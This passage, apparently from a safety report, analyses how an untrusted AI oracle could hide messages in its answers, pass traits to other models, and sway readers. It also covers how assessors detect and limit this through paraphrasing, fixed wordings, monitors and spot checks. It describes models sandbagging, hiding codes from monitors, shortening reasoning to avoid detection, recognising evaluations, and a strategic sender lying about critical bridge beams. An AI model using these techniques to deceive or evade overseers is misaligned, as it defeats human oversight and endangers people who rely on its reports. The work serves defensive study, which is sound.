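The assessor has to guess what the hidden message is about. If the paragraphs reveal the engineers' bank details and the assessor tests only for suspicion, the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them. Adding tasks never makes a message easier to hide, so a longer list is better.

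A message can also be useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the paragraph tells the copy only that the answer is "the same as" or "the opposite of" what a warning lamp will show next week. In a test without the lamp, the copy learns nothing about the answer and the gap is zero, but once it sees the lamp, it knows the answer for certain. The test has the same weakness with a receiver that waits for months before it acts.

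The receiver may also underperform on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than in most tests, because a receiver that ignored the paragraph completely would look suspicious. It has to do about as well as the sentinel to avoid a gap, and the assessor can make that harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels. This seems fair, although a capable receiver could probably estimate how well an ordinary reader would do.

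A positive gap can also mislead, because a sentinel that is worse at reading bridge reports will gain less from them even when they hide nothing. In one of the loan experiments, the sentinel scored only 48% because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own words first, its score rose to 65%, and much of the apparent gap disappeared.

The method is most useful when the assessor has access to the likely receiver and can safely replay texts to it. This is realistic when the receiver is another copy of the same model, but not when it is a human accomplice or an unknown system that finds the text online. An assessor therefore can't treat a small gap as a limit on how much a text can hide.

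### Shorter answers and a single permitted wording

The simplest remedy is to shorten the text, which reduces the number of bits it can hide roughly in proportion. At 0.6 bits per character, a 500-character explanation can hide about 300 bits, and a 50-character one about 30. To stay under 20 bits, operators would have to limit explanations to about 33 characters, or six words. A reader would lose most of the explanation long before the number of hidden bits became small.

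Operators can often reduce how much an answer can hide without shortening it, by allowing only one wording for each thing the oracle might say. Suppose the oracle picks one of 32 alloys and one of eight reasons, and a simple program puts them into a standard paragraph of 300 characters. The oracle then controls 8 bits, whereas it might control about 180 if it wrote the paragraph itself.

Attaching a longer text to each answer still leaves a fixed list of answers, so somebody has to think of the reasons beforehand.

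For freer texts, operators can at least discourage unusual choices. Roger and Greenblatt suggest marking an answer down if it illustrates an idea with anything but the standard example, such as the first one on the relevant Wikipedia page. A program that needs a large prime number would have to take it from a well-known library, and coding rules could fix the order of steps whose order doesn't matter. These rules seem sensible, but they reduce the room for hidden information by an unknown amount. Rules about wording also leave a model free to choose which facts to mention.

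### Rewriting the answer with another model

Operators can also have a weaker, trusted model paraphrase each answer before anyone sees it. Roger and Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in 2023. They built six schemes for hiding random messages in answers, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the answers. Some of the schemes used GPT-4, a stronger model. The researchers gave their schemes more help than a model would normally have, hoping to overestimate how much a model could hide.

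After the answers were rewritten, almost every scheme conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per 1,000 characters. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 85,000 characters, the length of a short book. Rewriting added about 5% to the price of an answer. It hardly affected the quality of the maths answers, but reduced the score on general instructions by 8%.

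The result was encouraging, but 2 bits is an average, and a single answer could leak more. The schemes that best survived rewriting sent 30-bit messages. By the researchers' formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact once in 13 attempts, and is otherwise lost, counts as about 2 bits per answer. That is a small leak for someone copying a long file, but a receiver that needs only one 30-bit message and can wait for it would need 13 answers on average, provided it could tell when the message had arrived.

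Roger and Greenblatt also expected the defence to weaken as the gap in ability between the two models grew. A weak model may not know whether swapping two lines of code is safe, and can't easily replace an unusual example with one that works as well. Both of their models are now very old, so the 3-bit figure should not be used for current systems.

Anwar and colleagues later tested rewriting on six signals that a model had been trained to place in loan summaries. Each signal carried 1 bit, whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which determined the correct loan decision. They used a mild rewriting instruction and a harsh one that told the rewriter to disrupt every possible signal. The table shows how often the receiver still made the correct decision.

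| Signal | No rewriting | Mild rewriting | Harsh rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Concerns that the summary raises | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Good or bad reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild version reduced only one signal to chance level. The harsh version disrupted the signals in formatting and wording much more, but it also removed or changed important content in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the signal. One summary turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". Engineers could not safely use a bridge report processed this way.

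Neither version did much against the last two signals, which lie in the meaning of the text. For example, a summary can present the same degree as a sign of ability or of overqualification. Even a good rewriter can remove such a signal only by changing what the text says.

These results are compatible with those of 2023, because a 1-bit signal fits within a limit of 2 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt showed that rewriting can make a long message slow to send, while Anwar and colleagues showed that a short one can get through almost every time. The later result matters more for an oracle with one damaging fact to reveal. However, it is weakened by the fact that the researchers planted each signal and used invented loan applications. A code that a model developed by itself might be less tidy and easier to destroy.

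They also tried a more promising kind of rewriting, meant to expose a hidden message instead of destroying it. They rewarded a small model when its rewrites of the coin-flip texts narrowed the gap, and penalised it if the receiver's answer changed. The model learnt to put the code into terms the sentinel could understand, and the gap nearly vanished. An overseer could then read the hidden message too. But this training needs a receiver to test and a task where the gap appears, so it works only against a code the overseer already has some reason to suspect.

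## Testing a language model for hidden messages

An overseer who has no reason yet to suspect a code can look for one by testing the model. Such a test can ask four different questions:

- Can the model hide a message in ordinary-looking text when someone tells it to?
- Can another model read the message?
- Does an observer notice that something is odd?
- Does the model hide messages when nobody has asked it to?

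The last question matters most to someone judging a bridge oracle, but most tests address the others, because a researcher can give a model a message and then check what happens to it.

A researcher who checks only whether the message arrives can't separate even these easier questions. Suppose a researcher tells the oracle to hide a phrase in a bridge report, and the contractor's copy of the oracle fails to find it. The oracle may never have put the phrase there, or the copy may have missed it. In the second case, the channel would work with a better receiver.

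In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) ran early tests of this kind on GPT-4-generation models and found limited but quickly growing abilities.

### Seven thousand texts with a known phrase inside

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined the sender and the receiver separately. They gave a model an everyday request, such as one for travel advice, along with a private phrase of one to four words and a rule for encoding it. The model had to answer the request normally while hiding the phrase in its answer. Another copy of the model then received the answer and the rule, and had to name the phrase. Finally, a conventional program that was given the phrase checked whether any of a fixed set of methods could reconstruct it from the answer. The experiment produced 7,200 answers, 400 for each combination of three models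 and six rules.

The receiving copies recovered 4,821 phrases, about two thirds of the total. In 168 of the failures, or about 7%, the program could reconstruct the phrase, so the sender had encoded it and the receiver had missed it. The true share could be higher, because the program recognises only the patterns written into it.

At first the program recognised too few messages. The rules specified how to turn the phrase into symbols, but most did not specify where in the text to put them. Under one rule, copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 331 of 400 phrases from texts in which the program found none. The researchers studied the texts, identified six further patterns, and added them to the program. It then found another 706 messages, carried by features of the wording that the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 23, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote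 eight.

| Sender | Phrases its own copy recovered | Phrases the program found at first | Phrases it found with six more patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.2% | 42.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.9% | 49.4% | 49.8% |

Gemini ranked last of the three models at hiding messages under the first version of the program and easily first under the second, although the texts were the same. The extra messages that the second version found are unlikely to be coincidences, because the program found no matches when the researchers checked 1,500 texts against phrases from other texts. It is less certain that the models chose these patterns deliberately, or that the receivers used them.

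The extra messages also suggest that two copies of a model may not need to agree on every part of a code beforehand. Gemini's copies recovered 636 of its 675 phrases, though nobody had told either side where to put the symbols or look for them. The instructions supplied the rest of the code, but the copies seem to have chosen the same positions, much as copies of one model did when they had to name the same city or number.

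The receivers recovered another 946 phrases that the program could not find and that did not appear openly in the text. Some were probably encoded in patterns that nobody has identified yet. Others were incomplete messages that the receivers repaired. Two of the rules did specify where each letter had to go, and under those rules the receivers recovered 294 phrases even though the sender had broken the rule.

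### Why neither failure nor success settles much

The result of a test depends heavily on which model tries to read the message. Tailor and colleagues gave the same 158 texts, all with phrases hidden in the same way, to each of the three models. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude recovered one. Gemini had written all but five of the texts, which may have helped it. But an assessor who tested only with Claude would have concluded that the texts were nearly harmless.

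The two weaker receivers had trouble mainly with picking the symbols out of the text. From 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude recovered 5 phrases without help and 57 once the researchers explained where and how to look. GPT-5.4 mini went from 16 to 30, and recovered all 72 when the researchers gave it the correct symbols. A short program can pick out the symbols without mistakes, so a receiver that can write and run code might not have this weakness.

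The phrase Gemini recovers may also differ slightly from the one the text carries. The researchers edited texts that Gemini had read correctly and checked which phrase each new version carried. When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was clearly getting the phrase from the text. When they changed a single character, it returned the old phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. For example, Gemini answered "media molds us" when the text carried "meeia molds us". It may have been correcting an apparent spelling mistake, but the experiment doesn't establish this, and in another case it returned the nonsense phrase "tolar is clean" unchanged.

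A test that only compared Gemini's answers with the original phrases would have counted those 44 cases as perfect transmissions, even though the receiver had combined the text with knowledge of English. Slightly garbling an oracle's answers to protect them can therefore fail to stop a hidden phrase, because the remaining letters suggest a lost one, but it would probably stop an encryption key, because no part of a random key gives any clue to the rest. Tests that use English phrases may exaggerate how reliably a model could send a key.

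The hidden messages were also short compared with the texts around them. The researchers drew their phrases from a list of 412, so a receiver that knew the list would need less than 9 bits to identify one. One of Gemini's texts used 96 words to carry a phrase of 12 characters. An oracle that names one of 32 alloys can convey at most 5 bits in a single answer, too few to identify one of those phrases.

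### Whether an observer notices

To test whether an observer could spot the hidden phrases, Tailor and colleagues used an AI monitor that knew neither the phrase nor the rule. It rated each text from 0 to 10 for how suspicious it looked, and the researchers compared these scores with its scores for ordinary answers by the same model to the same requests. Counting ties as half, the text with the hidden phrase scored higher in 98% of comparisons for one pattern in Gemini's texts and in 72% for another pattern under the same rule. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini read both patterns almost perfectly, so a message that is easy for the receiver to read isn't necessarily easy for an observer to spot.

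The comparison is rough because the two groups of texts answered partly different requests. Some of the high scores are also unsurprising. For example, the 96-word text is about a sports league and barely makes sense.

Some apparent successes involve no hiding. In a larger set of tests with six models, copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, recovered 9.3% of the messages. Nearly three quarters of the recovered messages appeared openly in the text. A test that counts only recovered messages would therefore greatly overstate the model's ability to hide them.

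The three models in the main experiment are fairly small. They were prompted to hide the phrase, given a rule, and assured that the receiver would know it. The results are strong evidence that models of this size can hide short messages when instructed to, but provide no evidence that any model does so unasked. Larger models can probably hide messages better.

An assessor also cannot rely on a model's refusal. *NEST* (2026), an evaluation of whether models can conceal their reasoning when told to, reports that in less than 1% of cases GPT-5.2 refused such an instruction but also carried it out. A test that scored refusals as safe would have misclassified these cases.

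### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can also leak information that nobody has asked it to hide. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for owls, to another through data that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. For their replication, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used models that anyone can download. The experiment has five steps:

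1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times, discard everything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 lists.
3. Train a "student", which is a copy of the original model, on those lists.
4. Train a second student on lists from a model that had no instruction about animals.
5. Ask both students for their favourite animal.

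With Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the student often picked up the teacher's preference. The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. The student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the student trained on ordinary lists. A statistical classifier scored 0.53 at telling a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance.

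The effect was far from universal. Students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favored those animals. Lists of chess moves had a weaker effect than lists of numbers, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

Other data can carry traits too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that an animal preference transferred in all eight new training tasks it tested, and proposed a method for detecting and preventing such transfer.

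### What this means for a constrained format

The numbers experiment resembles a narrow answer channel. A filter enforces a format that allows no words, yet the trait still gets through. When van der Weijden and colleagues shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then one, the effect grew stronger for every animal except the panda. They had expected it to weaken, because shorter numbers leave less room for a signal. They suggest that the signal becomes more concentrated when the teacher has fewer symbols to choose from.

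Counting bits still helps here if the count covers every answer the receiver collects. A list of ten one-digit numbers can carry about 33 bits, compared with about 100 for three-digit numbers. But the student learns from 10,000 lists, which can carry over 300,000 bits even with one-digit numbers, and a preference for one animal needs only a few. Limiting each answer therefore does little good if a receiver collects enough of them, and a model in training collects them all. An oracle that stops after 100 yes-or-no answers is much more limited, because those answers can carry at most 100 bits in total.

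The leak is also a poor way to send a specific message. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits in each of three groups (cities, animals and colours), using carriers that included two-digit numbers, chemical symbols and computer code. Student models tended to pick up related preferences too, and often one of these rose more than the teacher's own. A sender trying to make a later model favour one supplier might end up promoting a competitor, though the leak is still a way to influence that model.

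The leak is easier when the student trains on more than the teacher's answers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which is common when developers build a small model from a large one. With this method, a few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Operators who publish an oracle's probabilities along with its answers give any student far more to learn from.

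### Whether the two models need a common origin

The usual explanation of subliminal learning is that the teacher and the student began with the same weights. Training a student to imitate anything its teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, which can also pass on unrelated traits when both began with the same weights. The same change may have a quite different effect on a student that began with different weights.

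The evidence mostly fits this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether lists of numbers could pass three animal preferences between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in both directions. No student model's preference rate rose by more than 1.3 percentage points, and several fell.

Tang and colleagues tested the condition more thoroughly on small models in which they could vary one thing at a time. They counted the training runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives the share of such runs and how much the preference rose in them.

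| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
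| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

A shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. The effect between unrelated models was usually tiny, though the largest rises were not. The models were very small, most with 160 million parameters, and long training on number lists also damaged their ability to use language. The figures may not carry over to a modern system.

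Numbers may also be unusually poor at carrying traits between unrelated models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions research in which ordinary prose passed a trait between models of different designs. An assessor therefore has more reason to worry about a student that learns from an oracle's explanations than about one that learns from its numbers.

Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the signal. They recorded how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new lists by drawing each number independently at random with the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Shuffling an oracle's answers would therefore not remove this sort of leak, because it leaves the frequencies unchanged.

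### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on the training method. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They found that the effect peaked at an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's instructions. A student trained on lists with Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the question came with the same instruction, and in 12.9% when it didn't.

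Their title is too strong, since Tang and colleagues did find the effect in a small Pythia model after training all its weights. But because the effect is sensitive to instructions, an assessor who questioned the student without the standard instruction might find almost no sign of the preference, which would reappear once somebody used the model in its normal setting.

An oracle's operators should not train any model on the answers of a system they don't trust, however plain the format, and should be strictest about models from the same family as that system. This precaution is fairly easy to follow. They also have to tell whoever receives the answers not to train on them, because files of short, tidy answers are attractive training data.

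### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

Developers have begun to report on hidden communication when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, addresses whether the model can hide its reasoning. Astra writes out a chain of thought before it answers, which OpenAI monitors. This monitoring would fail if Astra could hide its real reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that Astra cannot do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is slightly more cautious and states only that the company has seen no evidence of it.

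This is reassuring only about messages that a model writes for its own use a moment later. Astra might still be able to hide a phrase in a bridge report for another copy to find, which is a different and probably easier task. In the experiments by Tailor and colleagues, much smaller models did this thousands of times.

The system card also gives reasons to expect less from the monitors. Astra has more control than its predecessor over what it writes in its reasoning. In one evaluation, it sometimes shortened its reasoning when it learnt that a monitor was present, and occasionally avoided detection that way. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning. According to the news site Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could silently solve mathematical problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. In another test, researchers told models to answer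 one question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra succeeded.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has no need to disguise that reasoning. OpenAI similarly suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. The negative result therefore provides less assurance than it would have for an older model, which had to write out most of its reasoning.

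OpenAI also tests how its models respond to messages from other agents. In one evaluation, a run passes if the model finds a message board but doesn't follow unauthorised instructions on it. Those messages aren't hidden, so the test doesn't show whether the model would notice or obey a hidden one.

### What a negative result can support

Suppose an assessor collects 1,000 bridge reports that the oracle wrote without any instruction to hide things, checks them all, and finds no hidden messages. If the check never misses a message, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such reports contain one. But checks can miss messages. The first version of the program used by Tailor and colleagues found only about 60% of the messages in Gemini's texts that the second version could find. With a check that catches 60%, the limit rises to about 0.5%. At that rate, there would still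 be a 39% chance of at least one hidden message in the next 100 reports.

The 60% figure is too high, because it leaves out messages in patterns that neither version recognised. An assessor can't measure how many such messages a check misses. Using several unrelated checks, including the measure of what different readers gain from a text, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

The calculation also assumes that the oracle behaves the same way in the test as in use. A strategic sender with one damaging fact to reveal might write thousands of clean reports first, and it might recognise the test. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, found references to being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples of the model's reasoning, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the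 model's alignment.

A failure under instruction is better evidence, but only if the researchers tried hard to make the model succeed. If a model can't hide a phrase even when the researchers supply the rule, allow many attempts and use the best available receiver, it is unlikely to manage alone. This help matters, since Claude went from five phrases to 57 on the same texts after some explanation. The model must also have been trying, because it could fail deliberately to keep the ability secret.

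Tests are more useful for comparing formats than for finding an upper limit on what a sender can get through. If the same sender gets 60% of its phrases through in free prose and 2% through in a standard paragraph, the operators have a good reason to choose the standard paragraph. They can also find weak points by checking which kinds of wording the successful messages relied on, and then specify that wording in advance.

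An assessor who finds no hidden messages should report the version of the oracle, the length and format of its answers, the patterns the check could recognise, the receivers that tried to read the answers, and the help they had. The result applies only to those conditions, so somebody has to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the oracle or a more capable model starts to read its answers.

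## Measuring how far a short answer moves its reader

People usually ask an oracle a question to help them decide what to do, so its answer can change their behavior even if it contains no hidden message. Limiting the answer to one word partly limits this influence, as the case for short answers assumes, because an argument needs room for facts and for replies to objections. But people also change their minds out of deference, simply because an adviser they think competent recommends something, and a recommendation fits in 1 bit. Experiments suggest that brevity reduces deference much less than it reduces persuasion by argument.

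### How much room an argument needs

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a single 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

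A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, further than its written message did. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that each model's message moved opinions by about 7 points. So a 200-word message that couldn't answer the reader's objections had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

The best predictor of persuasion was how many checkable factual claims a model made. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade. When GPT-4o concentrated on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

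Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, across 18,978 conversations. In a later round, the debaters got about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages.

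| Persuader | Words per message | Time per reply | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | About 14 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | About 10 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | About 10 points |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | About 8 points |

The limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, but messages that were four fifths shorter still had about 70% of the effect. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which fits the earlier finding that claims account for much of the persuasive effect. The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

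Even the limited AI wrote about 350 words in a typical conversation, and neither study tested a one-sentence answer, so extending the trend down to one word would be risky. In the 2025 experiments, the average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved opinions by 9.4 points. At 0.3 points per claim, an AI that made no claims would still move opinions by 7.7 points, which is hard to believe.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This makes the result somewhat less worrying for elections, but later fading doesn't help an engineer who reads an answer and orders steel the same afternoon.

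A text can also persuade without a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI-written summary among their search results moved towards its position, compared with people who saw no summary. Their attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, so operators should consider where an answer appears as well as its length.

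### What the AI-box games can show

Before these experiments, people who worried about persuasion often cited AI-box games like Yudkowsky's. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for two hours, and the AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly lets it out. The person playing the AI may not offer real bribes.

Yudkowsky won three of his five AI-box games, but the record looks less impressive because both losses came last. In an account quoted in *AI-box experiment*, he says that after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, he played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. Other players have reported both wins and losses. In the comments on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, one gatekeeper claims never to have lost. Another comment suggests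 that a gatekeeper could commit beforehand to giving every offer the same refusal.

These games are anecdotal evidence. The players were volunteers, and a surprising win is more likely to get written up than an uneventful game. By default the players reveal only the outcome, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeeper or whether it would have worked if the danger were real. The games also provide almost no evidence about narrow channels, because a player can type thousands of words in two hours.

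### Recommendations without reasons

The clearest evidence on one-word answers comes from a simulation of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight images for about two thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody learnt during the task whether they had been right.

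In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 participants did so 67.3% of the time. One version of the second experiment replaced the talkative robot with a machine that only displayed "enemy" or "ally" in a text box during the task, which is very close to a yes-or-no oracle. People reversed their choices almost as often when this machine disagreed (65.1%) as when a humanoid that spoke and gestured did (67.9%).

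The robot's random advice made participants less accurate. In the second experiment, their first choices were right 65.0% of the time, but accuracy fell to 41.3% when the robot disagreed. This is worse than tossing a coin because participants were usually right at first, so the robot mostly contradicted correct answers.

The task was designed to leave people unsure, which probably raised the figures. Participants who reversed their choice had been about 50% confident in it, while those who kept it had been about 67% confident. An engineer with drawings and a week to study them should be harder to sway. But people mostly consult an oracle about questions they find hard, so they may be unsure too.

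*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a test of whether a recommendation becomes weaker without its reasons. The researchers asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice written by ChatGPT, with its argument either included or deleted. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table gives the share of participants who then thought pushing was right.

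| Advice | ChatGPT, with argument | ChatGPT, without | Moral advisor, with argument | Moral advisor, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 70% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Don't push | 27% | 23% | 18% | 19% |

Reversing the advice changed the result by more than 40 percentage points, but removing the argument made no statistically detectable difference. Krügel and his co-authors suspect that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it.

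Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar with everyday problems, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for an agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. In their third study, 663 people received advice to take the selfish option. A recommendation accompanied only by a restatement of the problem moved them about 7 points towards that option, and adding good reasons had no detectable further effect. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way.

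This last result is a problem for the narrow channel, because if readers use reasons mainly to spot bad advice, a one-word answer gives them no reasons to check. The loss is probably greatest with an honest but unreliable system, whose explanations might contain obvious mistakes. A capable strategic sender would avoid absurd reasons, and readers are poor at catching subtler falsehoods. In the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

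Moral dilemmas may be a special case, because no argument can settle them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with correct answers, mostly about physics and probability. Students in a preliminary test got them right only 47% of the time. Some participants discussed a question with a language model for up to five minutes, while others saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the bare hints. Most questions for an oracle are more like physics problems than trolley problems, so limiting it to one-word answers probably removes some of its influence. However, true hints had no advantage over false ones.

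In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often questioned a robot's moral authority, and none wrote of following it blindly. Their responses deserve some weight because the setting was more realistic than an online survey. But people may not notice their own deference. Participants in the laptop study largely reported that the advice had not affected their answers, although on average it had.

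An assessor would do better to measure deference among the people who will use the oracle. The operators could replace its answers with random ones in a set of practice cases and count how often readers abandon a view they have written down. After 100 disagreements, the estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. The readers must not know about the replacement beforehand, and nobody should act on the conclusions they reach in these cases.

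### An adviser with one bit for each of 1,000 cases

Suppose inspectors must decide whether to repair or leave each of 1,000 bridge beams. Unaided, they would get 900 right. The oracle knows the true condition of every beam. The inspectors write down their own view of a beam, then read the oracle's one-word answer, and switch in 65% of the cases where it contradicts them.

A crude saboteur would give the wrong answer every time. It would contradict the inspectors in the 900 cases where they were right, and 585 of those would become mistakes. Adding the inspectors' own 100 errors gives 685 wrong decisions, which they would presumably notice.

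A strategic sender could instead lie about only the 20 beams whose failure would do the most harm and tell the truth about the other 980. If the inspectors are as accurate on these 20 as on the rest, they start with 18 right and two wrong. The lies lead them to abandon about 12 of the 18 correct decisions, leaving about 14 mistakes among the 20. On the other 980 beams, honest advice corrects 64 of their 98 errors, so total mistakes fall from 100 to 48.

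| How often inspectors switch when contradicted | Mistakes if the oracle always lies | Mistakes if it lies about 20 beams | Mistakes among those 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 20% | 280 | 84 | 6 |
| 65% | 685 | 48 | 14 |
| 95% | 955 | 24 | 19 |

The third column shows why a good overall record is weak evidence of safety. As the inspectors trust the selective liar more, their results look better, but they get more of the critical beams wrong. A laboratory that judged the oracle by its average accuracy would find it right 98% of the time and might well encourage the inspectors to rely on it more.

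The sender needs 1,000 bits in total only because there are so many cases. It needs just one bit to cause harm on any one beam. The figures are also consistent with the earlier limit based on baseline risk, since coin-toss advice would cause about seven mistakes among the 20 beams and one bit can at most double that number.

### Safeguards for readers

Operators can decide what each answer will trigger before they ask the question. As with follow-up questions planned in advance, this leaves less room for improvising and lets somebody check the possible actions first. The evidence for this approach is thin, and the prepared refusal in the AI-box game is only a commenter's suggestion. A fixed rule also makes people follow the oracle every time, so if "leave" means that nobody touches the beam, all 20 lies succeed. The rule helps only if the actions are safe enough, for example if "leave" means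 that the beam gets another inspection within a month.

Having people record their own judgement first is easy, but it isn't enough to stop them deferring to an AI. Every participant in the drone experiments did this, and most still switched when the robot disagreed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also had people choose before they saw an AI's suggestion. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, 32.3% of those with experience of AI switched, as did 40.2% of those without. Everyone in these experiments recorded a judgement first, so the results can't show whether people would have deferred more without that step.

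The record is more useful if a disagreement triggers a further check. Suppose that whenever the oracle contradicts an inspector, a second inspector decides without seeing either opinion. In the example with 20 lies, this happens for 116 beams: 18 where the inspector is right and the oracle lies, and 98 where the oracle corrects the inspector's error. If the second inspector is also right 90% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the first, about four of the 20 critical decisions will be wrong instead of 14, and total mistakes will fall from 48 to about 14. That seems well worth 116 extra inspections, although in practice two inspectors with the same training will often miss the same crack.

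Operators can also slow the reader down. Holbrook and colleagues cite research in which measures that made people think harder reduced excessive trust in an AI's advice on healthy meals. They suggest requiring people to take time to think before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. There is little evidence yet that either works for decisions with serious consequences.

There is better evidence for using questions with known answers, which let readers learn how reliable the oracle is. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who learnt the correct answer after each conversation later followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Trust usually started high and fell only when people saw mistakes, so readers who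 never see one may keep trusting a bad adviser indefinitely.

The known cases have to resemble the ones a hostile sender would choose to lie about. If the oracle lies about 2% of beams, and the operators know the truth about 50 beams picked at random, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one lie. With 150 known beams the chance rises to 95%, but operators could mistake a single lie among 150 answers for an ordinary error by an excellent oracle. They would learn more by concentrating the known cases among the beams whose failure would be most harmful, where this sender lies every time. They must also ensure the oracle can't recognise the known cases, for example from an old report it has read.

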